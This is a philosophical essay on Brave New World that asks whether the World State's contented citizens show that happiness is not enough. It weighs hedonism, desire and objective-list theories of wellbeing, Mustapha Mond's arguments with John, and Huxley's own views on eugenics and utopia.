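# Does Brave New World Show That a Happy, Managed Society Is Bad?

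## The World State and what its contented citizens are supposed to show

Aldous Huxley's dystopian novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a future world government, the World State, whose citizens are nearly all content because other people have made them so. Technicians grow them in bottles, nurseries train them to like the rank and work they will get, and a drug relieves any remaining unhappiness. Few readers want to live there, and people often cite the book as proof that happiness is not enough for a good life or a good society. Whether it proves this depends on what readers object to, because much is wrong with the World State apart from its citizens' contentment.

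The story opens in London in the year 632 After Ford, or AD 2540 (citizens date their era from Henry Ford's Model T). Ten World Controllers govern two billion people under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability". According to an editor's note in opentextbc.ca's annotated *Brave New World* (2014), the motto ironically echoes the French Revolution's "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity". Nobody in the World State gives birth. At the Central London Hatchery and Conditioning Centre, each embryo spends 267 days in a bottle on a conveyor belt before the staff "decant" it. Officials choose its caste long before then, from Alpha for leaders, through Beta, Gamma and Delta, to Epsilon for menial labour. Technicians split each egg meant for the three lower castes into as many as ninety-six identical twins, enough to staff a small factory. The lower the caste, the less oxygen they give the embryo, so that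 it grows up stunted.

Conditioning, training that fixes what a person likes, fears and believes without giving reasons, continues after children leave the bottles they are grown in. Recordings play to them in their sleep. A Beta child hears that Alphas work terribly hard and that Gammas and Deltas are inferior, and ends up glad to be a Beta. The students in Huxley's third chapter have heard "every one belongs to every one else", the slogan for the promiscuity the state expects, more than sixty-two thousand times, and they take it for a self-evident truth. Adults have soma, a drug that removes distress, and the feelies, films with touch and smell as well as sound. Schools teach no history. The state bans old books, though one Controller is rumoured to keep Bibles and poetry in a safe. The government exiles misfits to remote islands, and the police spray rioting crowds with soma vapour.

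The plot concerns a few people who do not fit in. Bernard Marx, an Alpha psychologist who resents being short for his caste, takes Lenina Crowne, a cheerful Beta, on holiday to a Savage Reservation in New Mexico, where people still marry, fall ill and grow old. They meet Linda, a World State woman left behind there years earlier, and her son John, who learned from a volume of Shakespeare how to put his feelings into words. Bernard brings them both to London. John becomes a celebrity, while Linda takes soma until she dies. Grieving, John tries to stop a soma distribution and sets off a riot. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, sends Bernard and his friend Helmholtz Watson, a gifted writer with nothing to write about, to the islands, and argues with John that stability should come first. John withdraws to an abandoned lighthouse to live alone, and whips himself to purge himself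 of civilisation. Sightseers arrive by helicopter, the whipping turns into an orgy that John joins, and the next day he hangs himself.

### Three things "bad" can mean

People usually argue that the citizens of the World State are happy but their society is bad, so happiness is not all that matters. One could dispute the first premise, since Bernard is miserable and John is dead, but the misfits are few and the argument is about everyone else. The problem is the word "bad" in the second premise.

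Calling the World State bad might mean that it is bad for its citizens, so that Lenina's life goes poorly for her whatever she thinks of it. It might mean that the society is worse than the available alternatives, even if it is tolerable. Or it might mean that creating the society was wrong because it involved doing things to people that nobody had the right to do.

The conclusion counts against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person who lives it. To reach it, the argument needs the claim that the society is bad for its contented citizens. A hedonist can agree that the World State is worse than the alternatives, if one of them would contain more pleasure or fewer discontented citizens like Bernard. A hedonist can also agree that somebody wrongly brought it about. Suppose a man slips a harmless mood-lifting drug into a colleague's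 coffee every morning. The colleague has better mornings and also a serious grievance, and a hedonist can consistently accept both. Such wrongs would be a problem for hedonism combined with the further doctrine that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. But that doctrine is about how to act, and a hedonist can drop it and keep the account of what is good for people.

Heathwood, in *Hedonism*, makes a related distinction between what is good for a person and what makes the world better. The philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two universes with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Nearly everyone prefers the first, which suggests that justice makes a world better in addition to the pleasure in it. This counts against hedonism as a theory of what makes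 the world good, but not as a theory of wellbeing, because no one in either universe has to be worse off than their pleasures make them.

Hedonists can explain the recoil from the World State by saying that readers have mistaken a moral judgement for a judgement about how well the citizens' lives go. Heathwood describes the same reply about a sadistic murderer's pleasure. People want to say that the pleasure did the murderer no good, but he may have benefited, and that may be part of what makes the crime so galling.

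Hooker's "sympathy test", from *The Elements of Well-Being*, is a rough way to check which judgement a reader is making: if we feel sorry for someone because her life lacks a certain thing, we must think that lacking it makes her life go worse for her. Pity for Lenina would be evidence that readers think her life is bad for her. Anger at the Controllers would fit the judgement that they did wrong. Most readers probably feel some of each, and the anger is easier to explain, since starving embryos of oxygen deserves it. Hooker warns that a lack of sympathy is weaker evidence than sympathy, because something else, such as blame, can block sympathy we would otherwise feel.

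### What the theories of wellbeing make of Lenina

Lenina is a better test case than an Epsilon because nobody has obviously damaged her. She is young, healthy and popular, and she likes being a Beta.

For a hedonist, Lenina's life goes well. Hedonists count every kind of enjoyment, including the pleasures of falling in love or solving a problem, and Lenina certainly lacks some of these. But on their view, things she never finds out about can harm her only by depriving her of the pleasure they would have brought. Hooker illustrates the point with an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. Hedonists would say the failure made her life no worse. John Stuart Mill would have rated Lenina's life lower, since he held that intellectual pleasures are worth more than equally strong pleasures of sensation. G. E.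 Moore later contrasted a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery with a full appreciation of *King Lear*, which Mond dismisses when he tells the students that history is bunk. Mill's ranking would put the appreciation of *King Lear* higher, but Moore and other critics doubted that such a ranking was still hedonism.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, whether or not the person ever learns of it. This explains why many people would refuse blissful ignorance, since they want the truth. Lenina shows no sign of wanting it, and what she does want arrives quickly. When Mond asks the students whether they have ever had to wait long for something, one boy recalls waiting nearly four weeks for a girl and says it was horrible. If one adds up the satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones, Lenina's life is excellent. By the same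 sum, though, turning a person into an addict with strong cravings and a steady supply could count as an improvement. Some desire theorists therefore leave out desires that exist only because of the change under discussion. That works for the addict, who had other desires beforehand, but not for Lenina, because the Hatchery conditioned her before she wanted anything. She gives one small hint of a desire of her own, too slight to support a verdict on her whole life, when she admits to her friend Fanny that she has not felt keen on promiscuity lately. Fanny reminds her of the slogan, and Lenina promises to make the effort.

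According to objective list theory, the third family of views, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Lenina has pleasure and perhaps friendship. Hooker thinks a person is autonomous only if she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her own value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. In his example of lost autonomy, a man controls a woman's choices by controlling her value judgements, which is close to what the people who run the sleep-teaching do.

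List theorists can therefore criticise the citizens' lives, as readers want, but more mildly than readers may expect. Hooker thinks each item on the list counts by itself, so even passive pleasures, such as agreeable dreams or a bedtime drink, make a life go slightly better. On this view, Lenina's life contains a real good but lacks several others. That makes it less good than it might have been, which is a weaker criticism than calling it bad. Joseph Raz, whose view Hooker is disputing, was stricter. He tied wellbeing to success in worthwhile pursuits, and denied that a pleasure adds to it if the pleasure has no bearing on the person's life as a whole. Hooker also leaves the appreciation of beauty off his list, except perhaps as a kind of knowledge, so on his view a life without Shakespeare is poorer only if it contains less knowledge or pleasure.

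A hedonist can object to any such list. If someone receives the items on it and is completely unmoved by them, Heathwood points out, it seems strange to insist that they benefit her. Lenina, for example, would very likely be bored by *King Lear*. A list theorist can answer that she would be bored only because of her conditioning. That may well be true, but it changes the complaint from what Lenina lacks to what somebody did to her.

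### Turning the knobs

Readers who already believe that knowledge and autonomy are good for people will see Lenina as deprived, but committed hedonists will not. The novel adds a strong reaction, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories that produce such reactions "intuition pumps". In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he says that they are stories rather than arguments, and that they have no conclusion but get the listener to say "Aha!" He first used the phrase against John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. Searle concluded from this that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand anything. Dennett did not think that all intuition pumps were bad, and he made many himself.

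Dennett's advice for testing an intuition pump came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested varying the story's details, or "turn[ing] all the knobs", to see whether the reaction survives. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, lists the five knobs that the two men found in the Chinese room thought experiment, including the size of the system and the speed of whoever is inside it. If changing a detail that shouldn't matter makes the reaction disappear, that detail was producing the reaction, not the supposed principle.

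We need to separate the World State's contentment from its other features. Huxley was writing a novel, so he had no reason to hold those features constant. At least eight of them accompany the contentment, and one can imagine a contented society without any one of them.

| Feature | In the World State | With the knob turned |
|---|---|---|
| Castes | Officials assign each embryo to one of five classes | Everyone starts with the same prospects |
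| Stunting | Technicians damage lower-caste embryos | Every embryo develops fully |
| Conditioning | Recordings instil beliefs without reasons | Children hear reasons and may reject them |
| Force | Police gas rioters, and Controllers exile dissenters | Dissenters stay or leave as they please |
| Drugs | Soma removes distress | People are content without it |
| Suppressed truth | Schools omit history, and Controllers ban old books | The books are on open shelves |
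| Lost art | Helmholtz writes propaganda jingles | Poets write what they like |
| Lost striving | Almost no wish goes unmet for long | People pursue hard aims and sometimes fail |

### When a feature matters only in company

The obvious procedure is to remove the features on the list one at a time and note whether the society still seems bad. Philosophers often use this method, but it has a known flaw, which Kagan (1988) named in *The Additive Fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains his objection with a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

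Kagan replied that Rachels's conclusion follows only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Someone else could describe a matched pair in which the killing seems far worse, and use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Kagan found that this reasoning also assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum to which each factor contributes a separate amount, and he asked why the factors should add rather than multiply.

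*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a Kantian view on which the values of happiness and virtue do not simply add up, because happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Brown argues that the problem is adding values without checking whether the parts overlap. Suppose the value of "X and Y" always equals the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is X, then "X and X" is worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is just X, so X must be worth nothing, and the same goes for everything else. Sums therefore make sense only for parts that do not overlap, and with this correction an additive theory can accommodate the Kantian view. Brown would prefer to call the mistake a "Naive Additive Fallacy". The correction does not save the one-knob test, though, because happiness can still make things better in one life and worse in another.

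We can examine the objection to suppressed truth by comparing four contented societies. In the first, everybody has the old books and nobody objects to them. In the second, a fire destroyed every history and play three centuries ago, and the inhabitants don't know such things existed. In the third, a ruler has locked his copies in a safe, but this has no effect because every household has its own. The fourth is the World State, where the Controllers have the books and the people do not. A reader might find only the World State objectionable on these grounds, and we can give that objection an invented size of 10.

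| | Nobody tried to take the knowledge | Somebody tried to take it |
|---|---|---|
| People have the knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| People lack the knowledge | 0 | 10 |

If the people of the World State got their books back, this reader's objection would fall from 10 to 0, so the loss seems to account for all of it. If a fire, rather than the Controllers, had deprived them of the books, the objection would also fall from 10 to 0, so the taking seems to account for all of it too. Together, the two features would account for 20 points of a 10-point objection. Worse, someone who first compared the society that had the fire with the one that kept its books would find no difference and dismiss lost knowledge as irrelevant, even though for this reader it is half of what makes the World State objectionable.

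Hooker would fill in the table differently. He would put something above zero in the box for the fire, because he thinks ignorance of important things makes a life go worse, whatever caused it. He too varies one thing at a time, comparing two lives that differ only in knowledge. The difference matters for the argument against hedonism. If the people who lost their books to the fire are worse off, something besides pleasure is good for them. But if the objection appears only when a Controller locks the books away, it may be an objection to the Controller, which a hedonist can share.

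The best remedy available is to test each feature in two ways, by removing it from the World State and by adding it to a society that has none of the others. Nobody can test every combination. Eight features, each present or absent, make 256 possible societies, and novelists and philosophers have worked out only a handful of them in any detail.

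## The argument between the World Controller and the Savage

In chapters 16 and 17 of Huxley's novel, Mustapha Mond argues that nobody can remove the World State's features one at a time. He says a government that wants its people to be happy needs the castes and has to give up great art, free science, religion and heroism. If he is right, a contented society that let people read freely could not last, and readers who object to the safe where he locks up forbidden books are objecting to something happiness requires.

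The conversation takes place in Mond's study, where the police have brought John, whom Huxley calls the Savage, along with Helmholtz and Bernard after the riot over soma. John is ready to lie or bluster, but Mond is good-humoured and quotes Shakespeare at him. According to a note in opentextbc.ca's edition, the line is Caliban's description of the music on his island in *The Tempest*. Shakespeare is illegal, but Mond says that since he makes the laws, he can also break them.

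### What happiness is supposed to rule out

When John says that *Othello* is better than the feelies, Mond agrees at once. So he can't defend the World State by claiming that its people are missing nothing. He has to say that the loss was worth it, and his reasoning about art goes roughly like this:

1. *Othello* is better than anything the World State produces.
2. Tragedies like *Othello* require social instability.
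3. Instability makes people unhappy.
4. So a society has to choose between happiness and great art.
5. Happiness is the better choice.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Mond says you can't make tragedies without instability, just as you can't make cars without steel. His citizens want only what they can get, and they get it. They have no wives, husbands or children to feel strongly about, and they don't fear death, so their lives contain no material for a tragedy.

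Mond's claim that nobody can write tragedies without social instability is plausible. Helmholtz half believes it, and thinks Shakespeare wrote so well because he had so many painful and insane things to get excited about. But *Othello* has already been written, and printing it would take no instability, so Mond needs another reason to ban it. He gives two that are hard to reconcile. He says the state bans old things, particularly beautiful ones, because beauty attracts people and he wants them to like new things. He also says that people couldn't understand *Othello* anyway. But a ban deprives only people who could understand the play, so if nobody could, the state would not need one.

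Most citizens of the World State probably couldn't understand Shakespeare's tragedies, and Huxley shows why when John reads *Romeo and Juliet* aloud to Helmholtz. Helmholtz has already turned pale and trembled at one of Shakespeare's poems, and he loves the poetry of the orchard scene. But when Juliet begs her mother not to make her marry Paris, he laughs until he cries. The state has taught him that "mother" is a dirty word and that it's silly to fuss over having one man rather than another. He also laughs at Tybalt's body lying uncremated, because the state cremates its dead to recover their phosphorus.

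Conditioning stops Mond's citizens from following Shakespeare, but Mond mistakenly blames their happiness. Someone as happy as Helmholtz who had grown up in a family would not have laughed at *Romeo and Juliet* as he did, and a miserable man with Helmholtz's conditioning might well have.

Mond could reply that the citizens are happy only because of their conditioning. In chapter 3 he tells the students that family life and exclusive love dam up feeling until it bursts out, like water from a pipe with a single hole, and that people who feel so strongly can't be stable. Even if this is a good reason to live without families, it doesn't justify making families incomprehensible. People can understand ways of life they don't share, and many enjoy *Romeo and Juliet* without having lived through a family feud.

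There is also a small counterexample in chapter 12. Helmholtz writes a poem about solitude and reads it to his students, who report him, and his Principal threatens to sack him. Bernard, who sees him soon afterwards, thinks he seems profoundly happy. (The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, also denies that happiness and art exclude each other.)

Mond opposes science because he thinks it causes instability. He was once a good physicist and got into trouble for it. He says that what the World State calls science is a cookery book to which nobody may add a recipe without permission. His evidence that science is dangerous is the Nine Years' War, in which the combatants used anthrax bombs. He says that after the war people were ready to let others control even their appetites.

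Mond's point about anthrax bombs is a serious argument for controlling anthrax, but a much worse one for forbidding the publication of a biology paper, as he does in chapter 12. He considers the paper masterly. But it explains life in terms of purpose, and he worries that it might persuade some of the cleverer citizens that happiness is not the highest good, which he thinks is "quite possibly true". Yet a person can believe that knowledge matters more than happiness and still be happy. Mond has given a reason to think that the paper threatens the official doctrine, and he treats that as a threat to people's happiness.

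Mond reads to John from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who both thought that people turn to God as they lose their youth and prosperity. Citizens of the World State stay youthful until they die, so Mond concludes that they have no losses for religion to make up for. At most, this shows that they don't need the Bible. It doesn't explain why he has to lock it in a safe, especially as he thinks there probably is a God. John protests that it is natural to believe in God when alone at night and thinking about death. Mond answers that people believe things because they have been conditioned to, and that the state makes sure nobody is alone. But the citizens have also been conditioned to believe in the World State, so Mond's reason for dismissing belief in God applies equally to that belief.

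Mond's argument about heroism is stronger. He calls heroism a symptom of political inefficiency. People are heroic when there are wars to fight, temptations to resist or loved ones to defend, and a well-run society has fewer of these. Admiring firefighters doesn't give us a reason to start fires. But his argument applies only to virtues that exist to deal with misfortune. People in a free and peaceful society might still want to do difficult things.

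### Cyprus and Ireland

John asks why the Hatchery doesn't make everyone an Alpha Double Plus, since it can produce any kind of person. Mond laughs and says that the Controllers don't want their throats cut. He says an Alpha would go mad if he had to do the work that an Epsilon doesn't mind doing. Mond then describes two experiments.

In A.F. 473, the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and resettled it with a specially prepared batch of 22,000 Alphas. They gave the settlers all the farm and factory equipment and left them to run the island. The settlers neglected the land, went on strike in every factory and ignored the laws. Those with menial jobs schemed to get better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. By the time it ended, 19,000 were dead, and the remaining 3,000 unanimously asked the Controllers to take over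 again.

The lower castes normally work seven and a half hours a day, and Mond says that three or four would be technically easy. In the Irish experiment, more than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers had given people more leisure by putting the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day. This led to unrest and a large increase in soma use. Since then, the Controllers have left thousands of plans for labour-saving machines unused in the Inventions Office, and they keep a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer than synthesising food.

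Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, concludes from the Cyprus experiment that war appears to be the natural state of fully developed humanity. In his reading, the Controllers seem to have found by experiment that they can't preserve much human quality without destroying happiness. Farrell fairly describes what Mond wants his visitors to believe.

Mond makes a claim about cause and effect, that a society of capable people will destroy itself, but the Cyprus experiment is no evidence for it because Huxley made up the results. If he had written that the Cypriot Alphas prospered for a century, that wouldn't have been evidence that such societies work either. The invented civil war can still help readers decide whether they would rather live through one or under the Controllers.

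Even if both experiments had really happened, they wouldn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The settlers of Cyprus were intelligent, but they were also Alphas, whom the state had conditioned for Alpha work while lower castes did the cleaning. Mond himself says that Alphas would suffer acutely in a narrower life. So the experiment tested what happens when people trained to be at the top of a hierarchy have to live without lower castes to do the menial work. Nobody tried it with people who had been brought up to share the chores.

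Nobody tried the all-Alpha society on Cyprus with better machines. The Alphas there fought over menial jobs, and Mond's Inventions Office is full of plans that could eliminate such work. He won't use them because when Ireland moved to a four-hour working day, people became restless and took more soma. But the state had conditioned the Irish workers, like everyone else, to hate solitude, and had kept old books from them. It isn't surprising that they filled three and a half extra hours a day with soma. People with a different upbringing might have been just as restless, but we can't learn that from the Irish experiment.

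Mond also mentions a third set of communities, apparently without noticing that they undermine his case. People too independent for ordinary life are exiled to islands, which he describes as a reward. He says Helmholtz will meet the most interesting men and women in the world there, and he almost envies him. When Mond himself was in trouble as a young physicist, he was offered an island where he could have carried on with pure science. If free thought led to misery and civil war, each of these islands should be like Cyprus.

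Huxley never shows the islands where dissidents are exiled, so the reader has only Mond's description of them. The islands may depend on supplies from the mainland, and Mond has a motive for making exile sound pleasant. Still, his word is also the only evidence for the Cyprus experiment.

### "The tears are necessary"

John accepts that happiness rules out the things he loves, and argues that it isn't worth giving them up to be happy. He doesn't make any of the objections above.

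John tells Mond a story about the Girl of Mátsaki. Any young man who wanted to marry her had to spend a morning hoeing her garden, which was full of magic flies and mosquitoes. Most gave up, and the one who could stand the biting married her. Mond replies that in civilised countries men can have girls without hoeing for them, and that there are no mosquitoes. John says that this is too easy, and that nothing in the World State "costs enough".

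John might mean that suffering is valuable because of what it leads to. The young man cares more about his wife, or proves something about himself, because of the mosquitoes. Or John might mean that a life with some suffering in it is better in itself, even if nothing comes of it. A hedonist can accept a version of the first view, as long as the suffering leads to something more enjoyable. Huxley gives an example in the last chapter, when John spends hours carving a bow at the lighthouse. After weeks in London, where he only had to press switches, the skilled work gives him intense pleasure, and he catches himself singing. This horrifies him because he has come there to suffer for the way he treated his mother, so he makes himself sick with mustard and water and then whips himself.

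John is an unreliable advocate for his own side. Farrell notes that Huxley made both John and Bernard less admirable as he revised the manuscript, and thinks John is clearly insane by the end. John's work making a bow is a better argument for the value of effort than his whipping himself.

Mond agrees that people need some danger, so once a month everyone has to undergo a treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate. It floods the body with adrenaline and is supposed to be the complete physiological equivalent of fear and rage. Mond says that it has all the tonic effects of murdering Desdemona without the inconveniences. John replies that he likes the inconveniences. He is right that the treatment leaves something out, since the patient's rage, unlike Othello's, isn't about anything. But the treatment also avoids the harm that real rage can do, such as Desdemona's death.

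John then says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin instead of comfort. Mond tells him that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy", and John defiantly agrees. Mond adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, to starve, to have lice, to live in fear of tomorrow, to catch typhoid and to suffer unspeakable pain. After a long silence, John says he claims them all.

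John should not have agreed to accept typhoid along with poetry, because a society can let people read *Othello* and still vaccinate them. Mond never shows that having poetry requires accepting disease, and John is too proud to challenge him. Huxley later admitted that he had given John too narrow a choice.

John also had a better claim available, and his use of the word "right" comes close to it. People can have a right to be unhappy even if they have no reason to be. They have a right to marry someone unsuitable or to climb a dangerous mountain, and one can defend this without thinking that bad marriages or falls are good for them. The right prevents anyone else from making the decision. If John had said only that he should be free to refuse soma, Mond's list of diseases would have been irrelevant.

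Mond and John agree about the value of art. They disagree about whether people can have it and be happy as well, which is a question of fact, and about whether a Controller may decide the matter for them. Farrell instead sees the debate as a standoff between people who understand each other perfectly but have different basic values. Mond says much the same. When John calls the citizens degraded, Mond answers that they are degraded only by some other standard, and that "you've got to stick to one set of postulates". But Mond has just used another standard himself by saying that *Othello* is better than the feelies. By the World State's standard, a play that made people restless would be worse.

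### Mond as a competent judge

Mond's agreement about *Othello* makes him an interesting case for Mill's ranking of intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that one pleasure is better than another if all or nearly all people who know and can enjoy both prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. He thought these people would not give up the higher pleasure for any amount of the lower.

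It would be hard to find a better-qualified judge than Mond. He has read Shakespeare and done original physics, and he can have all the feelies and soma he wants. He thinks *Othello* is better, sometimes regrets the science, and sighs after banning the biology paper that it would be fun not to have to think about happiness. Helmholtz is qualified too. He is a squash champion, reputed to have had 640 girls in under four years, and he has come to regard sport and women as second best. (John agrees with them, but he is so ashamed of enjoying the feelies that his vote is worth less.)

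When Mond had to choose between an island where he could do science and a place on the Controllers' Council, he took the Council. He explains that he chose to serve other people's happiness rather than his own, and he calls this a duty. Mill's test excludes choices made from duty, so giving up science does not count as a preference for lower pleasures. It is more awkward for Mill that Mond might think *Othello* better without thinking it more pleasant. In that case, his verdict would support an objective list that includes art, rather than Mill's version of hedonism.

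Suppose he does mean pleasure. Under the test, people who can enjoy both *Othello* and the feelies are then better off with *Othello*, but that doesn't directly settle what a ruler should do for people who can't. Replacing a Delta's feelies with a copy of the play would make his life worse, so Mond could accept everything Mill says and still order more feelies.

However, Mond's government creates the Deltas and decides what they will be able to enjoy. It therefore has to ask which capacities are worth giving them, and here Mill's ranking does apply. If no amount of the lower pleasures makes up for the higher ones, it is a terrible mistake to create people who can enjoy only the lower. Mond ranks pleasures as Mill does when he thinks about his own life, but ignores the ranking when he plans everyone else's. His only excuse is that the alternative is war, and his evidence for that is the Cyprus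 experiment.

Mill's test has a weakness that the World State makes worse. Lenina loves the feelies, but her preference doesn't count because she can't enjoy Shakespeare. The only qualified judges are Controllers and people whose conditioning has partly failed, and one would expect these people to have unusual tastes. A sceptic could say that the test excludes everyone who would have chosen differently. Mill can answer that it would also exclude someone who couldn't enjoy bodily pleasures, and that Mond and Helmholtz plainly can. That answer is reasonable, but it still leaves the test relying on two or three people out of two billion.

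### How happy the citizens are

So far we have assumed that the World State's sacrifices do make its citizens happy. Lenina and Henry Foster tell each other that "everybody's happy now", but a recording repeated those words to them 150 times a night for twelve years. They would probably say it whether or not it was true, so their behavior is better evidence.

Some citizens of the World State really are happy. After a Solidarity Service, a kind of religious orgy with soma, Huxley describes Fifi Bradlaugh as full of a rich and living peace, and he seems to mean it. Mond says that the lower castes, who make up eight-ninths of the population, are happier than the people above them. Bernard attends the same service as Fifi and feels nothing. He pretends to hear the Greater Being coming because everybody else is shouting that they hear it, and he leaves more miserable than he arrived. But Bernard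 is short for his caste and people laugh at him for it, so a defender of the World State could blame his unhappiness on a mistake in how he was made.

This is harder to say of the Director of the Hatchery, who is so conventional that he threatens to send Bernard to Iceland for not being infantile enough. More than twenty years earlier, he lost a girl, John's mother Linda, in a thunderstorm on the Savage Reservation. He tells Bernard that he still dreams about searching for her under the trees. Then he remembers how he is supposed to behave and insists that there was nothing emotional about it.

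Benito Hoover, by contrast, is so good-natured that people say he could have got through life without ever touching soma. Their remark implies that most people couldn't. Huxley adds that Benito never suffers from the malice and bad temper that others need soma to escape.

Lenina takes a fair amount of soma. She has two grammes on an ordinary evening out with Henry, half a gramme to get through an official's boring speech, and one and a half when John leaves her on the roof after the feelies. By then she is in love with John. Trying dozens of other men hasn't helped, and she tells her friend Fanny that the soma works but that she still likes him "in the intervals". She later complains that he has made her miserable for weeks. While thinking about him at work, she forgets whether she has given an embryo its injection against sleeping sickness, and as a result a young administrator will die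 of the disease twenty-two years later.

One could object that John is an accident, since the World State doesn't normally contain men who kneel and recite Shakespeare. Without him, Lenina would probably have stayed fairly cheerful, but she had been growing bored with Henry and tired of promiscuity before she met John. She also bursts into tears when Bernard makes her look at the sea at night, though she recovers once he takes her home.

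The compulsory monthly dose of fear and rage is harder to explain away, since everybody gets it. When Lenina hears that John isn't coming to a party, she feels a dreadful emptiness, breathlessness and nausea, which Huxley says are normal at the start of the treatment. So the state makes all its citizens feel awful once a month for their health. Mond would compare it to exercise, and perhaps it is no worse than that. But it means the Controllers haven't managed to breed or train people who can stay well on contentment alone.

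The citizens seem content most of the time, with a good deal of help from drugs. This is less happiness than Mond claims, and it makes the World State a poor test of hedonism, because some readers may object to it only because they noticed that Lenina is not very happy.

### What happens to people who are not content

In his lecture to the students, Mond says that the Controllers gave up force long ago because it didn't work. They had machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers", who wanted to go back to nature and consume less, at Golders Green, and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum. Then they turned to slower but surer methods: growing babies in bottles, conditioning and sleep-teaching. They also closed the museums and suppressed every book published before A.F. 150.

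The World State hasn't given up force completely. At the Park Lane Hospital, John interrupts the distribution of soma to 162 Deltas, tells them it is poison and throws their pills out of the window. They attack him, and Helmholtz joins the fight on John's side. The police arrive in gas masks. Three of them spray soma vapour, four fire anaesthetic from water pistols, and a machine plays Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech Number Two (Medium Strength), in which a loving voice asks everyone why they aren't being happy and good together. Two minutes later the Deltas are kissing one another in tears. The police evidently expect riots, since they have recordings in different strengths.

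The riot is weaker evidence against the World State than it looks. The Deltas are demanding their soma, not freedom, and John has told them that he will make them free "whether you want to or not". He is the first person in the scene to use force, and the police may well save his life. Their method is disturbing, though, because it changes how the rioters feel. Ordinary police would have pulled the rioters off John and left them angry, but these Deltas go home without having had the chance to stay angry about a real injury to them.

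Mond exiles Bernard and Helmholtz to islands. Bernard begs on his knees not to be sent. Mond has him carried out and sedated, and remarks that if Bernard had any sense, he would see that his punishment is really a reward. Helmholtz does see it that way. He asks for a bad climate because he thinks he would write better with plenty of wind and storms, and they settle on the Falklands. Mond once had the option of staying if he gave up his unorthodox ideas, but neither Bernard nor Helmholtz has that option. Mond also says it is lucky there are so many islands, since otherwise he supposes he would have to put them all in the lethal chamber.

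These measures fall on people the state has failed to make content, so an objection to them is not necessarily an objection to the lives of contented citizens like Lenina, whom nobody needs to exile. If Mond let Helmholtz publish his poems and released the biology paper, the complaint about force would be much weaker, but Lenina's life might not change at all.

Mond's treatment of John is the hardest to defend on Mond's own principles. When John claims the right to be unhappy, Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to it. The next morning John asks to go to the islands with his friends. The islands are full of people who don't fit in, John would not threaten anyone's stability there, and Mond has said that living on one is a reward. Mond refuses because he wants "to go on with the experiment".

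## What Huxley and his early readers objected to

When Huxley wrote *Brave New World*, he agreed with Mustapha Mond about more than most readers would guess. He favoured eugenics, distrusted democracy, and thought it might take a dictatorship to save civilisation from collapse. So he did not object to some of what repels people today about the World State.

### Wells and Los Angeles

*Brave New World* began as a parody of H. G. Wells's *Men Like Gods* (1923). In Wells's novel, a party of Englishmen enters another dimension, where science, shared property and selective breeding have done away with politics, prisons, madness and disability. Huxley (1963), in *Utopias, Positive and Negative*, recalled that he had been allergic to this kind of optimism since childhood and had decided to write a parody before he finished reading the book. But the idea of a bad utopia interested him so much that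 he forgot about Wells.

The World State's drudgery and its worship of Henry Ford certainly don't come from Wells, who, as Farrell points out, wanted to free people from servile work and from business interests. They owe more to America, which Huxley thought the rest of the world would come to resemble. He called Los Angeles "the City of Dreadful Joy". California, he wrote in a letter, was the nearest thing to Utopia that anyone had yet seen, but after a day of it one began to pine for the slums of Dostoevsky's St Petersburg. (He moved to southern California in 1937 and stayed for the rest of his life.)

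Farrell compares the novel with "Science and Civilisation", an essay from about the same time in which Huxley asked who would control the society of the future. In Huxley's account, a "humanist" ruler would want everyone to be of the best physical, intellectual and moral quality, and nobody to suffer injustice or have to leave their talents unused. An "economist" ruler would serve industrialists and financiers, who need as many customers as possible with as few different tastes as possible. This ruler would have no use for liberty or clever citizens, and would rather do without new science because nobody can predict its effects.

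Huxley thought the economists would build the World State. He was much less worried about the humanists, though he expected they might have to sacrifice a good deal of liberty and use "dictatorship and scientific propaganda" to prevent anarchy. He also believed that population growth, especially among the lower classes, was degrading the species, and that only eugenics could stop this. According to Farrell, many progressive intellectuals thought the same.

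Huxley and many present-day readers would disagree about the Hatchery. Huxley objected to breeding people for stupidity, so he would have objected much less if a humanist dictator had used the same bottles to produce healthy, gifted people. Many readers now would still object to the dictator.

### Goods that spoil when everyone has them

In "Boundaries of Utopia" (*Virginia Quarterly Review*, 1931), Huxley gave another reason to doubt that a whole society could be happy. He argued that some good things get worse when more people have them. If everyone travels, places become alike and there is less reason to go. Crowds of nature lovers spoil the countryside they came to see. Money adds less and less to happiness as people get richer. Some experiences are precious only because few people can have them, so an equal society would lose them. He suggested that such a society set up exclusive clubs,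 secret societies, religious sects and witches' covens, so that everyone could enjoy belonging to a superior minority. Farrell calls this suggestion quixotic.

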